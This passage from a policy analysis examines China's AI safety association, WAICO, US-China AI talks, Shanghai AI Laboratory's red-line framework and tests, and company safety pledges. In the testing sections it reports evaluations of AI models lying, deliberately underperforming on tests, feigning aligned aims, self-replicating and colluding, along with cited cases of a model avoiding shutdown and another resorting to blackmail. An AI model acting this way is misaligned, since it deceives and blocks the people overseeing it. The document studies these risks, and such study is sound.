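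China Daily, KBC and China Economic Review do not name the association or any of its members in their accounts of the founding. Some members may still have advised the foreign ministry, which has few technical staff and relies on outside think tanks. The Asia Society analysis gives Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua as an example and lists Fu Ying as its honorary dean. Any who did were acting as the ministry's usual advisers, which Xue and Fu would have been without the association.

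The association's own six-point text made the United Nations the central platform and proposed no new institution. Li proposed WAICO five months later. The omission fits the guess that the drafters in Paris regarded new institutions as the foreign ministry's business, and it shows that Beijing did not use the association to float the idea. WAICO stands outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Xue had introduced the association in Paris as a way to implement the same initiative, but the foreign minister and the president put their names only to WAICO.

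### Did WAICO replace the association?

In September 2025 the newsletter Geopolitechs, sceptical of the association since its launch, wrote that WAICO was in effect "set to replace" it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance and would be China's answer to the British, French and American institutes. The article, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, predicted that WAICO would represent China and its allies internationally, including at the UN, while the Cyberspace Administration of China kept to domestic regulation.

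The newsletter correctly predicted where Beijing would put its effort. The premier proposed WAICO, the president promoted it abroad, and an agreement was signed within a year. The association, though older, has had no such proposal, promotion or agreement.

The comparison with the British and American institutes has held up less well. WAICO belongs to 29 governments, so it cannot represent China alone, and its published aims do not include testing. It would be no more useful than the association to an American official looking for a Chinese partner to examine a model.

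The association remained active, holding its closed-door evening on testing and standards in the same city two days after the signing. The organisers listed delegations from six countries, none of which the press named as a WAICO founder. Beijing may be content for WAICO to deal with developing countries while the association talks to countries that have safety institutes. But nobody has announced such a division, and both lists are incomplete.

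"Replace" is also misleading because the association had been China's main vehicle only by its own description. In Paris, a vice-premier spoke for the government. WAICO took little away from the association because it had never had much of a role between governments.

### From Geneva to the trade talks

China and the United States first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, and officials from the White House and the State Department led for the United States. In Lima that November, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The channel did not continue after the Biden administration. The Asia Society analysis attributes this mainly to the participants, who were generalist diplomats and White House staff without technical knowledge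 of advanced models or authority over them.

Xi and President Trump agreed on a new AI dialogue at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Beijing listed it as a formal outcome, while Washington at first issued no statement of its own. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

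The first session took place in New York on 20 September 2026, as part of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a short Xinhua report, devotes one sentence to AI and names no other participants. Four days later, the Chinese commerce ministry described the session as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

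Xi visited the White House that same week, and the two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it a "China–US AI dialogue" and said the next round would be in November.

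The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) in InfoCom, a Greek technology magazine. In mid-November it was still not publicly known who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Whoever receives a warning in Beijing will need to judge within hours whether a misbehaving model is dangerous. Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT could supply people who know how to do that, but the association has no staff of its own and could at most suggest names.

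Placing the talks under the trade mechanism disadvantaged the academics, whose best connection is with the foreign ministry. That ministry ran the Geneva talks, but in 2026 it praised the dialogue without leading it. On 28 September its spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and repeated that the UN should have the central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, the ministry referred him to the "competent department". It did not name the department, but the commerce ministry had announced the first session, and the official in charge of the talks was He.

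The association may have a route to He through the National Development and Reform Commission. The Asia Society analysis credits him with lasting influence there, and Singer and colleagues suspected that the commission was the department behind the association. Both links are guesses, however, and there is no sign that He has ever consulted the association.

### What happened in November

At a dinner in New York in November, Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings, and he expected them to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said the Americans would raise the subject during the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, as the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix reported in iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026).

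Testing before release is similar to the topics on the programme of the association's July evening. This was the first time a government had put on its agenda with China the subject on which the association says it represents the country. If China sent one of the association's experts to discuss it, that would be the strongest evidence yet that the Chinese government takes the association's claim seriously.

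Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. This goes further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xinhua's version was vaguer. Xi, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Yao would agree, but the science ministry used much the same wording in its 2021 ethical norms, so the phrase cannot be credited to the association.

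The Shenzhen meeting does not seem to have been the promised dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the dialogue's date as 27 November and reported that the two teams had been settling the agenda and participants, in person and online, under the trade mechanism. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, the caption to Abiri's Caixin comment article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still gave the next dialogue as due that month. Whether it took place on the 27th is unconfirmed, as are the names of the Chinese participants.

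This leaves open whether association experts helped to prepare it. The agenda resembles that of the Munich dialogue in February, where Fu Ying's centre and Brookings discussed loss of control, the grading of risks and misuse by non-state groups. After the September summit, Bessent raised uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors as possible subjects, according to Yeni Safak. In October, a social media account belonging to China's state broadcaster suggested that the November round could cover standards for classifying and grading risks, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

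All three Munich subjects came up in public discussion of the official talks within nine months. Fu Ying's centre may have helped to put them there, since such meetings are meant to bring subjects into official talks. But a framework that a national standards committee issued in September 2025 also covers loss of control, help with biological weapons and the grading of risks, so Chinese officials could have taken the subjects from it. Even if the centre deserves credit, the association does not, because the meetings are older than the association.

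The published accounts are not detailed enough to reliably identify advisers. Xinhua named three people in New York, and Zeng Yi could have attended without being mentioned. The association's absence from the reports is therefore good evidence that it did not lead anything, but weak evidence that its experts gave no advice.

### The agencies that would have to act

According to the Asia Society analysis, written after the May summit and before the talks began, the choice of Chinese participants matters so much because of an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know most about testing advanced models lack the power to regulate them, and the agencies with that power lack the knowledge. The analysis lists five things a government would need to bring together, and no Chinese agency combines all five: technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy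 and access to the top leaders. The table shows each agency's responsibilities, as described in that analysis, and its known ties to the association.

| Agency | What it would bring to the talks | Known tie to the association |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Control of online content, algorithms and data; clearance of generative AI services | None |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Two of its think tanks are members |
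| National Development and Reform Commission | Planning, investment and infrastructure | One of its officials has confirmed government backing |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and innovation policy | Backs one member, BAAI |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomacy and general principles | Relies on Xue Lan's institute for advice |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls and trade measures | None |
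| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Policing of networks, intelligence | None |
| People's Liberation Army | Military uses of AI | None |

The association has its strongest ties to the agencies that promote AI or discuss it abroad, and has no known tie to those that could order a company to stop an activity on security grounds. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission that oversees the Cyberspace Administration, so warnings about AI that pass through that agency are likely to reach the top leadership quickly. A warning from Yao would have to go through another channel.

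He Lifeng can also do only so much. He can negotiate, but his portfolio is finance and trade, and the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry would have to carry out any agreement to test models before release. Zhang Guoqing, the vice-premier who went to Paris in 2025, oversees industry. The foreign ministry has even less to offer because it lacks the rank and budget to direct any of the others. This gap between negotiating an agreement and carrying it out made Geneva what the Asia Society analysis called "a channel, not a process".

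The analysis takes a fairly favorable view of the association. It says the leading figures hold no "formal negotiating authority" but have considerable influence in the system and are the most likely source of the working-level expertise and trust that government talks will need. It urges Americans to deal with them directly and says that officials, including those from the American institute, have not seriously done so. It would treat Zeng's presence on the Chinese team as a sign of how Beijing approached the talks.

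It also suggests that, because the American institute is a government agency and the association is a network, neither has an obvious counterpart, and the talks might therefore force China to concentrate model testing in a smaller group of the association's eight members, with real powers. The analysis considers this desirable. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT would be natural candidates. The association would have supplied the people but would itself matter less, because American officials would have a more suitable body to contact.

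None of this had happened by late November 2026. The leaders' agreement in Shenzhen also suggests that bureaucracy is not the only problem. They could promise to keep humans in charge of major military operations without any technical body, because the promise involves no measuring or checking. The Asia Society analysis itself accepts that mistrust and rivalry are fundamental. Bessent's account of Shenzhen came days after Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and in the same interview he called Chinese AI models "dangerous". Two governments on such terms may get no further than promises of this kind, which don't require a safety institute.

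### Who represented China

The table covers the main government channels on AI since the association's launch. "Not named" means the reports do not mention the association taking part, though individual experts may have advised the delegation.

| Channel | Who represented China | Was the association present? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025 | Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing | Yes, at a side event | The Tsinghua organisers' report; Xinhua on Zhang's speech |
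| International network of safety institutes, 2025–26 | Nobody | No | The British institute's list of members |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science and technology | Not named; staff of Xue Lan's institute took part | The institute's own account |
| WAICO founding, July 2026 | Wang Yi, foreign minister | Not named | China Daily, KBC |
| First AI dialogue with the United States, New York, September 2026 | Vice-Premier He Lifeng | Not named | China Daily, Global Times |
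| Meetings with President Trump, May to November 2026 | Xi Jinping | Not named | Asia Society, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Rediff |
| Next AI dialogue with the United States, planned for 27 November 2026 | Not announced | Unknown | United Daily News |

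## Model testing, standards and company pledges

Chinese institutions already test AI models, the subject Bessent raised in November 2026, and members of the association do much of this work. It is less clear whether the association itself contributes anything. For each piece of work, it helps to ask who did it, who paid for it, whether it binds anyone, and whether it would exist without the association.

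The answer about money is nearly always the same. Since the association has no known budget, the members presumably paid for their own work.

### Shanghai's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI, at WAIC in July 2025. It is the most developed Chinese framework for severe AI risks. It guides developers of general-purpose models through six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

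The yellow and red lines at the centre of the framework are older than the association. In July 2024 the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed a "45-degree law", under which AI safety should improve in proportion to AI's abilities, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on WAIC 2025, he also suggested yellow lines for warning and red lines for stopping. This was seven months before the launch in Paris, so the framework would almost certainly exist without the association.

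In the finished framework, a red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning tied to a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. To decide where the lines fall, researchers consider together the environment in which people use a model, the source of the threat, and what the model can do. A model that is tolerable in one combination may be dangerous in another. For cyberattacks, the environment might be an anonymous criminal network or a state operation run from isolated computers. The source might be criminals who want cheaper attacks or a government team with several targets. The relevant abilities include writing code and knowing about security weaknesses.

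Test results then determine each model's zone. Developers can release a green-zone model as usual if they keep monitoring it. Yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled release. For red-zone models, developers should suspend development, release or both until they have reduced the risk.

The framework is much more specific than the association's six-point text from Paris, which does not explain what should happen when a model reaches an early-warning threshold. But it is not binding. Shanghai AI Laboratory cannot order Alibaba or DeepSeek to suspend anything, and there is no sign that a regulator would have to act on a red result.

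### What the laboratory tested

Shanghai AI Lab published its first test results together with the framework, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Researchers tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The other ten came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers concluded that no model had crossed a red line.

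Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026. It updates five of the seven risk areas and reports tests of 13 newer models, with a cut-off date of 31 January. Zhou is a co-author. The table shows what the researchers looked for and found in each area.

| Risk area | What the tests examined | Result, July 2025 | Update, February 2026 |
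|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles; carrying out an attack alone, from finding a weakness to exploiting it | No model crossed the yellow line | 17 harder scenarios; models still failed tasks that needed long planning |
| Biological and chemical | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge; refusing dangerous requests | Most models might be in the yellow zone | Not updated |
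| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive |
| Strategic deception | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on tests | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in yellow | Making 1–5% of training data bad was enough to cause wider dishonesty |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pretending to share the developers' aims while pursuing others | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents picked up unsafe habits as they added to their own memory and tools |
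| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in yellow | New scenarios in which the model has few resources or faces termination |
| Collusion | Several AI agents cooperating in fraud | No zone assigned | Not updated |

In the hacking puzzles, a model receives a description of the task and control of a virtual computer loaded with security tools and connected to the internet. It works by trial and error to break into a target system and find a hidden string of text called a flag. The laboratory took 40 professional-level puzzles from CyBench, an academic collection. The puzzles measure how much help a model could give to a moderately skilled attacker.

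In the 2026 edition, the models quickly solved easy and medium-difficulty puzzles. They usually succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes. Two months later, Yao and the other signatories of the London declaration gave a much more alarming account of what frontier systems could do. The two accounts probably concern different models, but they suggest how quickly a reassuring test result can go out of date. Neither edition covers models released after January 2026.

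The results were least certain for biological and chemical risks, the gravest danger. The researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models, and said that firmer claims would require detailed study of how an attack might happen. Seven months later they left this area as it was. They did not explain why in their summary, but it may be the hardest area to test well, since testing requires specialists and sensitive material.

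Unlike the first edition, the 2026 edition also includes tests of remedies. Liu and colleagues reported that a new training method reduced the shift in a model's opinions under persuasion by up to 62%. Written safety reminders gave agents only superficial protection against picking up bad habits. Developers can use such findings directly. It is less clear whether any model had moved closer to a red line, because the summary no longer sorts the models into zones.

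### Borrowed software and ordinary access

AI Frontiers cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, who saw the laboratory's work as becoming more like British and American evaluations in both the risks it tests for and the methods it uses. The laboratory's use of Inspect, the British institute's software, is one piece of evidence for this.

The laboratory reports a fairly small role for Inspect, which its researchers used for two tests of how well models use tools to complete multi-step tasks. One was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that can require browsing the web, reading files and running code. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 61.2% of them and DeepSeek-R1 50.3%, with five attempts allowed per question. The other was a set of 307 problems from American programming competitions. For the remaining tests of general ability, such as mathematics and coding, the laboratory used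 OpenCompass, a Chinese platform that it runs itself.

The researchers then combined general ability and ability in a particular risk area into one capability score, with each counting for half. They first put every test on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised score = (model's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

On GAIA the lowest score was 4.9 and the highest 61.2, so DeepSeek-R1's 50.3 becomes (50.3 − 4.9) ÷ (61.2 − 4.9), or about 0.81. If a stronger model had scored 90, the same 50.3 would have become about 0.53. The capability score is therefore useful for ranking a group of models but could not serve as a red line, because a red line has to stay fixed when new models arrive.

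A more important limit is access. The laboratory reached all the closed models through paid APIs that any customer can use. It ran most of the open models on eight Nvidia A100 chips and used outside providers for the largest. Neither edition describes a company letting the laboratory test a model before release, as OpenAI did with o1 for the British and American institutes. In practice, the laboratory could warn the public about a dangerous model only after its release.

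The choice of models improved between the editions. The 2025 edition tested eight Chinese models, all open and from two companies. The 2026 edition also tested eight, but they came from six companies, and two of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-max and ByteDance's Doubao, were closed. It no longer included a DeepSeek model. Neither edition included any of Shanghai AI Laboratory's own models. The laboratory could apply its framework to them without anyone's permission, and publishing the results would be a good way to show other developers that it takes the red lines seriously.

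### Version 2.0 and open models

By November 2026 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had issued version 2.0 of the framework. Its red lines cover areas such as cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. Much of the framework depends on whether the developer can restrict access to a model, monitor its use or withdraw it.

Developers of open models lose these powers on release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work at Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), therefore adapted version 2.0 to such models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They kept the red and yellow lines but argued that tests before release should trigger a response earlier than they would for a closed model. They also added a fourth factor to the original three, "societal resilience", which is roughly how well society can withstand the harm.

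Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining the largest ones takes a lot of computing power and expertise. The London signatories expected lone individuals to become dangerous soon too. Both could be right if small models soon catch up with today's largest ones, but a developer who relied on the first view would have little time to adjust.

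The paper also does not examine loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is debatable, because if an open model started to copy itself or resist shutdown, its developer could not switch off copies that other people were running. The paper says the subject will be added if the evidence changes.

Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its best models, has put its name to the view that open release is irreversible and needs stricter thresholds. Fu Ying was less cautious about open models in Paris, and Z.AI has a commercial reason to be less cautious than she was. However, the framework is guidance for the whole open-model community and, by its own account, offers no definitive answers. It does not commit Z.AI to withholding a dangerous model. CnAISDA had little to do with the framework. Neither Concordia AI nor Z.AI is a member, and the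 paper thanks participants in two workshops that Concordia AI co-hosted, one with the American organisation FAR.AI.

### Tests and standards at other members

CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, predates the association. IAPS found that its tests covered gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". CAICT's report on Fangsheng prominently mentioned Geoffrey Hinton's fear of AI taking over, and one set of questions apparently checked whether a model would appeal for rights of its own. This touches on the academics' concerns, but most of the testing was about what a chatbot says.

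The emphasis had changed little by January 2026, when CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) surveyed industry practice. It describes a safety benchmark, run by CAICT's industry alliance, that covers content, data security and ethics and is meant to help companies stay within the rules. For tests of dangerous abilities in models, it gives only foreign examples, including METR, an American group that measures what AI systems can do. CAICT did not mention the tests that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a fellow member of the association, had published six months earlier.

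CAICT is aware of these dangers. In the same document it described experiments in which OpenAI's o3 avoided being shut down in 7 of 100 tests and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of one scenario. Its own test figures cover a more ordinary problem, how often models make things up. Language models did so in more than 10% of outputs, and models that also handle images and other media did so in more than 30%.

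CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for how companies should organise themselves to manage AI risk, and its parent ministry's standards committee published a plan for a wider set of standards in July 2025. This work is more promising than a laboratory's guidelines because a ministry can make standards mandatory, but CAICT can do it without the association. The AI safety governance framework guided by the Cyberspace Administration came out of a separate process, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to two bodies under that regulator.

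Less is known about the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Singer and colleagues counted it among three members that had done substantial work on safety evaluations, along with CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Together, the three had tested for outputs ranging from text that might harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues said the quality of the evaluations was sometimes unclear. IAPS thought BAAI contributed more by bringing scientists together than through technical work.

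Researchers at the Institute of Automation helped produce another set of tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026). Zeng Yi is the senior author. Of the 21 authors, 18 list the Institute of Automation, which is a member of the association, and 20 list the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, which is not. A foreign reader would reasonably credit the work to the Beijing institute, so the association gets no visible benefit even though a member contributed to the kind of research a safety institute does.

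### What Tsinghua and Shanghai showed in July 2026

The association's evening workshop in Shanghai in July 2026 is the best example of members presenting technical work under its name. Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress on a safety benchmark and on automated evaluation of frontier AI. Automated evaluation generally means using software, often other AI models, to write test questions or mark the answers. It matters because new models are now released faster than human testers can examine them, but an automated marker may share the blind spots of the model it is marking.

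Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented the Safety Capability Maturity Model. In software engineering, a maturity model usually grades how well an organisation manages its work, from improvised at the bottom to measured and steadily improving at the top. If the Shanghai model follows this pattern, it would grade how well a developer can handle the dangers of its AI models, complementing the framework of red and yellow lines, which covers how dangerous those models are.

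The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University gave no details of the levels, the evidence a company would have to provide or any company that had tried the scheme. There is no sign that Chinese regulators plan to require it. Grading companies on safety would suit the association, since some members have the technical knowledge and CAICT has the contacts. But the association would need rules on conflicts of interest and staff to handle appeals.

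### The pledges of December 2024

Chinese companies made their main collective safety promises two months before the association was launched. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contains six promises and a list of 17 companies:

- Internet and technology groups: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business.
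- AI companies: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm.
- The security company 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

The signatories include DeepSeek, which the English translation calls "Beijing DeepQuest", but not Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models.

The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models before releasing or updating them, protect data, secure their infrastructure, tell the public about the limits of their models and do research on frontier safety. Singer (2025) noted in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that Western developers had made similar promises. AI Frontiers found that the commitments closely mirrored those that companies from several countries made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

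The Chinese text is similar in outline but much weaker on severe risks. Each company sets its own "realistic safety risk baselines". For large models, tests are to focus on general reasoning and on performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. The promises do not mention weapons or cyberattacks, or say that a company will hold back a model that fails a test.

The commitments are voluntary, and CAICT has not published any penalty for breaking them. The only enforcement is public opinion and whatever pressure CAICT can apply. That pressure may be considerable, since a company that depends on the industry ministry's goodwill would be reluctant to embarrass the ministry's think tank.

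### The version with the association's name

On 26 July 2025 the association hosted a three-hour plenary session at WAIC, the conference's first to focus on AI safety. There, CAICT president Yu Xiaohui presented the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* with representatives of Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID. Secrss, a Chinese security news site, republished CAICT's announcement and the full text.

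In June 2025 Singer and colleagues suggested that this conference would be an early test of the association's influence, depending partly on whether concrete commitments followed. The association passed in the sense that a set of commitments appeared, but their text gives less cause for optimism.

The first five promises are almost unchanged. A new seventh promise covers international cooperation, including sharing experience of how to identify and reduce risks, and training people to use AI. The association's influence is easiest to see in this promise, since international exchange is its main activity.

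The sixth promise, on frontier safety, changed most. In 2024 companies promised to look for bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in applications such as AI agents and robots. In the 2025 version, which carries CnAISDA's name, they instead promise to assess and prevent the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", which it does not define. Concordia AI thought the new text put slightly more emphasis on frontier safety, but noted that it no longer mentioned agents or robots. The 2025 version also dropped the phrase "uncontrollable elements", which was the closest the companies had come to acknowledging loss of control, the danger that most worries CnAISDA's Yao and Zeng.

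At the same session Yu warned that AI could be misused to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "high-risk scenarios" may be his institute's cautious way of referring to them. If so, the new wording replaces one serious danger with another. But a company could equally take the phrase to mean bank fraud.

The companies made the promises themselves in 2024, but in the 2025 text the members of the association "solemnly launch" them. No company is a member, and the published text has no list of company signatures. It names CAICT as the leader of the initiative.

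### Did DeepSeek drop out?

AI Frontiers reported that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent from the second round". DeepSeek's absence may be a retreat by China's best-known developer, but it means little if the 2025 text did not come with a list of signatories.

The number of signatories also suggests that DeepSeek is still on the list. Concordia AI reported that a new website run by CAICT and the alliance showed five companies (Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin) joining the original 17. CAICT still gave the total as 22 in January 2026, which is correct only if DeepSeek is counted. Most likely, DeepSeek had not withdrawn its 2024 pledge and nobody had yet asked companies to sign the new text, though DeepSeek has been silent on the new version.

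The five new signatories make phones, network equipment or security software, and none is a leading developer of large models. Their signatures broaden the group but do little to address frontier risks.

### What the companies have published

CAICT began collecting examples of how companies were keeping their promises in March 2025. By July, 18 companies had made disclosures, and the website summarised 43 common practices. Concordia AI found these summaries fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies' actions. The disclosures follow the six promises of 2024, so they cover the alliance's text rather than the one bearing the association's name.

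According to CAICT's January 2026 survey, China Mobile has internal guidelines on AI risk, and Alibaba has written down its compliance points on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. CAICT used OpenAI as its example of a company that had decided which frontier risks it would accept, apparently because it had no equally good Chinese example.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of company policies, counted twelve developers with published frameworks, which typically set thresholds for dangerous abilities and include commitments to pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names twelve such developers, none of them Chinese. Most are American, and the others include South Korea's Naver, Canada's Cohere and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. AI Frontiers wrote in October 2025 that compliance with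 the Seoul commitments was patchy everywhere and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them.

Z.AI's guidance on open models, written with Concordia AI and published in November 2026, is the most substantial publication by a signatory since then. It goes far beyond the commitments, which call only for "appropriate" safety measures when a company releases an open model.

### What would exist anyway

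The table covers the remaining questions for each piece of work. Where the source of funding has not been disclosed, the organisation that did the work presumably paid for it.

| Work | Who did it and presumably paid | Does it bind anyone? | Would it exist without the association? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk framework and tests, 2025–26 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Concordia AI | No | Yes; Zhou proposed the lines in 2024 |
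| Open-model framework, November 2026 | Concordia AI and Z.AI | No | Yes; neither is a member |
| CAICT's testing and the alliance's benchmark | CAICT and the alliance | No, though they help companies follow binding rules | Yes |
| BAAI's evaluations | BAAI | No | Yes; they are older |
| ForesightSafety Bench | Zeng Yi's group | No | Yes |
| Tsinghua's benchmark and automated evaluation | Tsinghua | No | Probably |
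| Safety Capability Maturity Model | Shanghai AI Laboratory | No sign of it | Probably |
| Company commitments, December 2024 | The alliance and 17 companies | Only by their own promise | Yes; they are older |
| Commitments framework, July 2025 | CAICT, with other members | No company is named in it | Perhaps not in this form |

The association's clearest contribution is a venue for public statements. At its July 2025 plenary, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre for innovation at the National Development and Reform Commission, praised Zhou's 45-degree law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. He also said that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government", which Concordia AI described as the first public confirmation of this by an official. This was very probably the statement that AI Frontiers later mentioned without naming the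 speaker. A speech at the association's own event carries more weight than a casual answer to a question, but Huo did not announce any money or powers.

Providing a platform has some value. Zhou's ideas reached an economic planning official, and CAICT's president spoke publicly about weapons in front of Hinton and Bengio. But CAICT's survey six months later presents the 2025 commitments as a CAICT initiative and mentions the association only under international cooperation.

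The association has also missed an obvious opportunity to combine two members' work. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published red lines, tests and a rule for suspending dangerous models. The same week, CAICT reissued commitments that contain none of these, though most of China's leading developers have signed them. Representatives of both institutions were present when the commitments came out, and CAICT said at the time that it would use "testing and verification" to put them into practice. The two members and willing companies could agree to run the laboratory's tests on the signatories' models before release without a new law or a large staff, but nobody has announced such an agreement.

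## How the academics' advice reaches Chinese policy

Chinese developers have little reason to submit their models to Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests unless officials press them to. Whether they do therefore depends largely on whether the association's academics can persuade officials. Its four best-known figures, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, all have ways of reaching decision-makers, nearly all of which predate the association.

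### The routes

The table draws mainly on the study by Singer and colleagues.

| Who | Route | Whom it reaches | Older than the association? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Chaired an expert committee on AI governance | Ministry of Science and Technology | Yes, by 2021 |
| Xue Lan | Outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet | The premier's government | Probably |
| Zeng Yi | Member of the same expert committee | Ministry of Science and Technology | Probably |
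| Zeng Yi | Directs the city's AI safety institute | Beijing city government | Yes, by September 2024 |
| Fu Ying | Former vice minister | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Yes |
| Andrew Yao | Letter from Xi Jinping | Xi himself | Yes, June 2024 |
| Andrew Yao | Teaches an elite computer science class | AI start-ups and research institutions | Yes |
| IDAIS participants | Presenting their joint statements | Senior officials and company executives | Yes, since 2024 |
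| Several | The association's plenary session at WAIC | An official of the National Development and Reform Commission | No, July 2025 |

Xue has the most regular access. He chaired the committee that published the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms, and his institute makes recommendations on domestic AI rules. But the science ministry mainly funds research, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes most of the binding rules. None of the four academics is known to hold a post advising the CAC.

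The official title of Xi's letter to Yao calls it a reply, so Yao presumably wrote first. Singer and colleagues say the letter praised his scientific work, and they mention nothing in it about AI risk. It probably still helped him when he gave his stark warning in Shanghai a few weeks later, because few officials would have wanted to silence a scientist whom Xi had just praised in public. Yao can also reach companies through graduates of his undergraduate programme at Tsinghua, who work at some of China's leading AI start-ups.

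Fu Ying's contacts are in diplomacy, but she was already working on AI in 2019. That year she led the drafting of a set of AI principles, one of which was that AI should be safe and controllable.

Chinese universities and think tanks also write unpublished reports for officials. These may be the most direct way for an academic to propose a rule, and they are the hardest to trace, because outsiders see neither the advice nor the officials' response. So a lack of visible influence is only weak evidence that the academics have none.

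Academics can also give their advice publicly through state media. In July 2023 Global Times, a nationalist party newspaper, published a text by Zeng based on his briefing to the UN Security Council. MIRI quotes his warning there that AI might cause human extinction "in the short-term and the long-term". Three years later the same newspaper accused American executives who warned about AI of trying to contain China.

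The only new route the association has clearly created is its plenary session in Shanghai, where an economic planning official praised Zhou Bowen's ideas about safety. The association may also have raised the academics' standing in Beijing, as Singer and colleagues expected. Nobody outside the government can observe that directly, so the best test is whether official documents changed after February 2025 in ways the academics had asked for.

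### The Politburo session of April 2025

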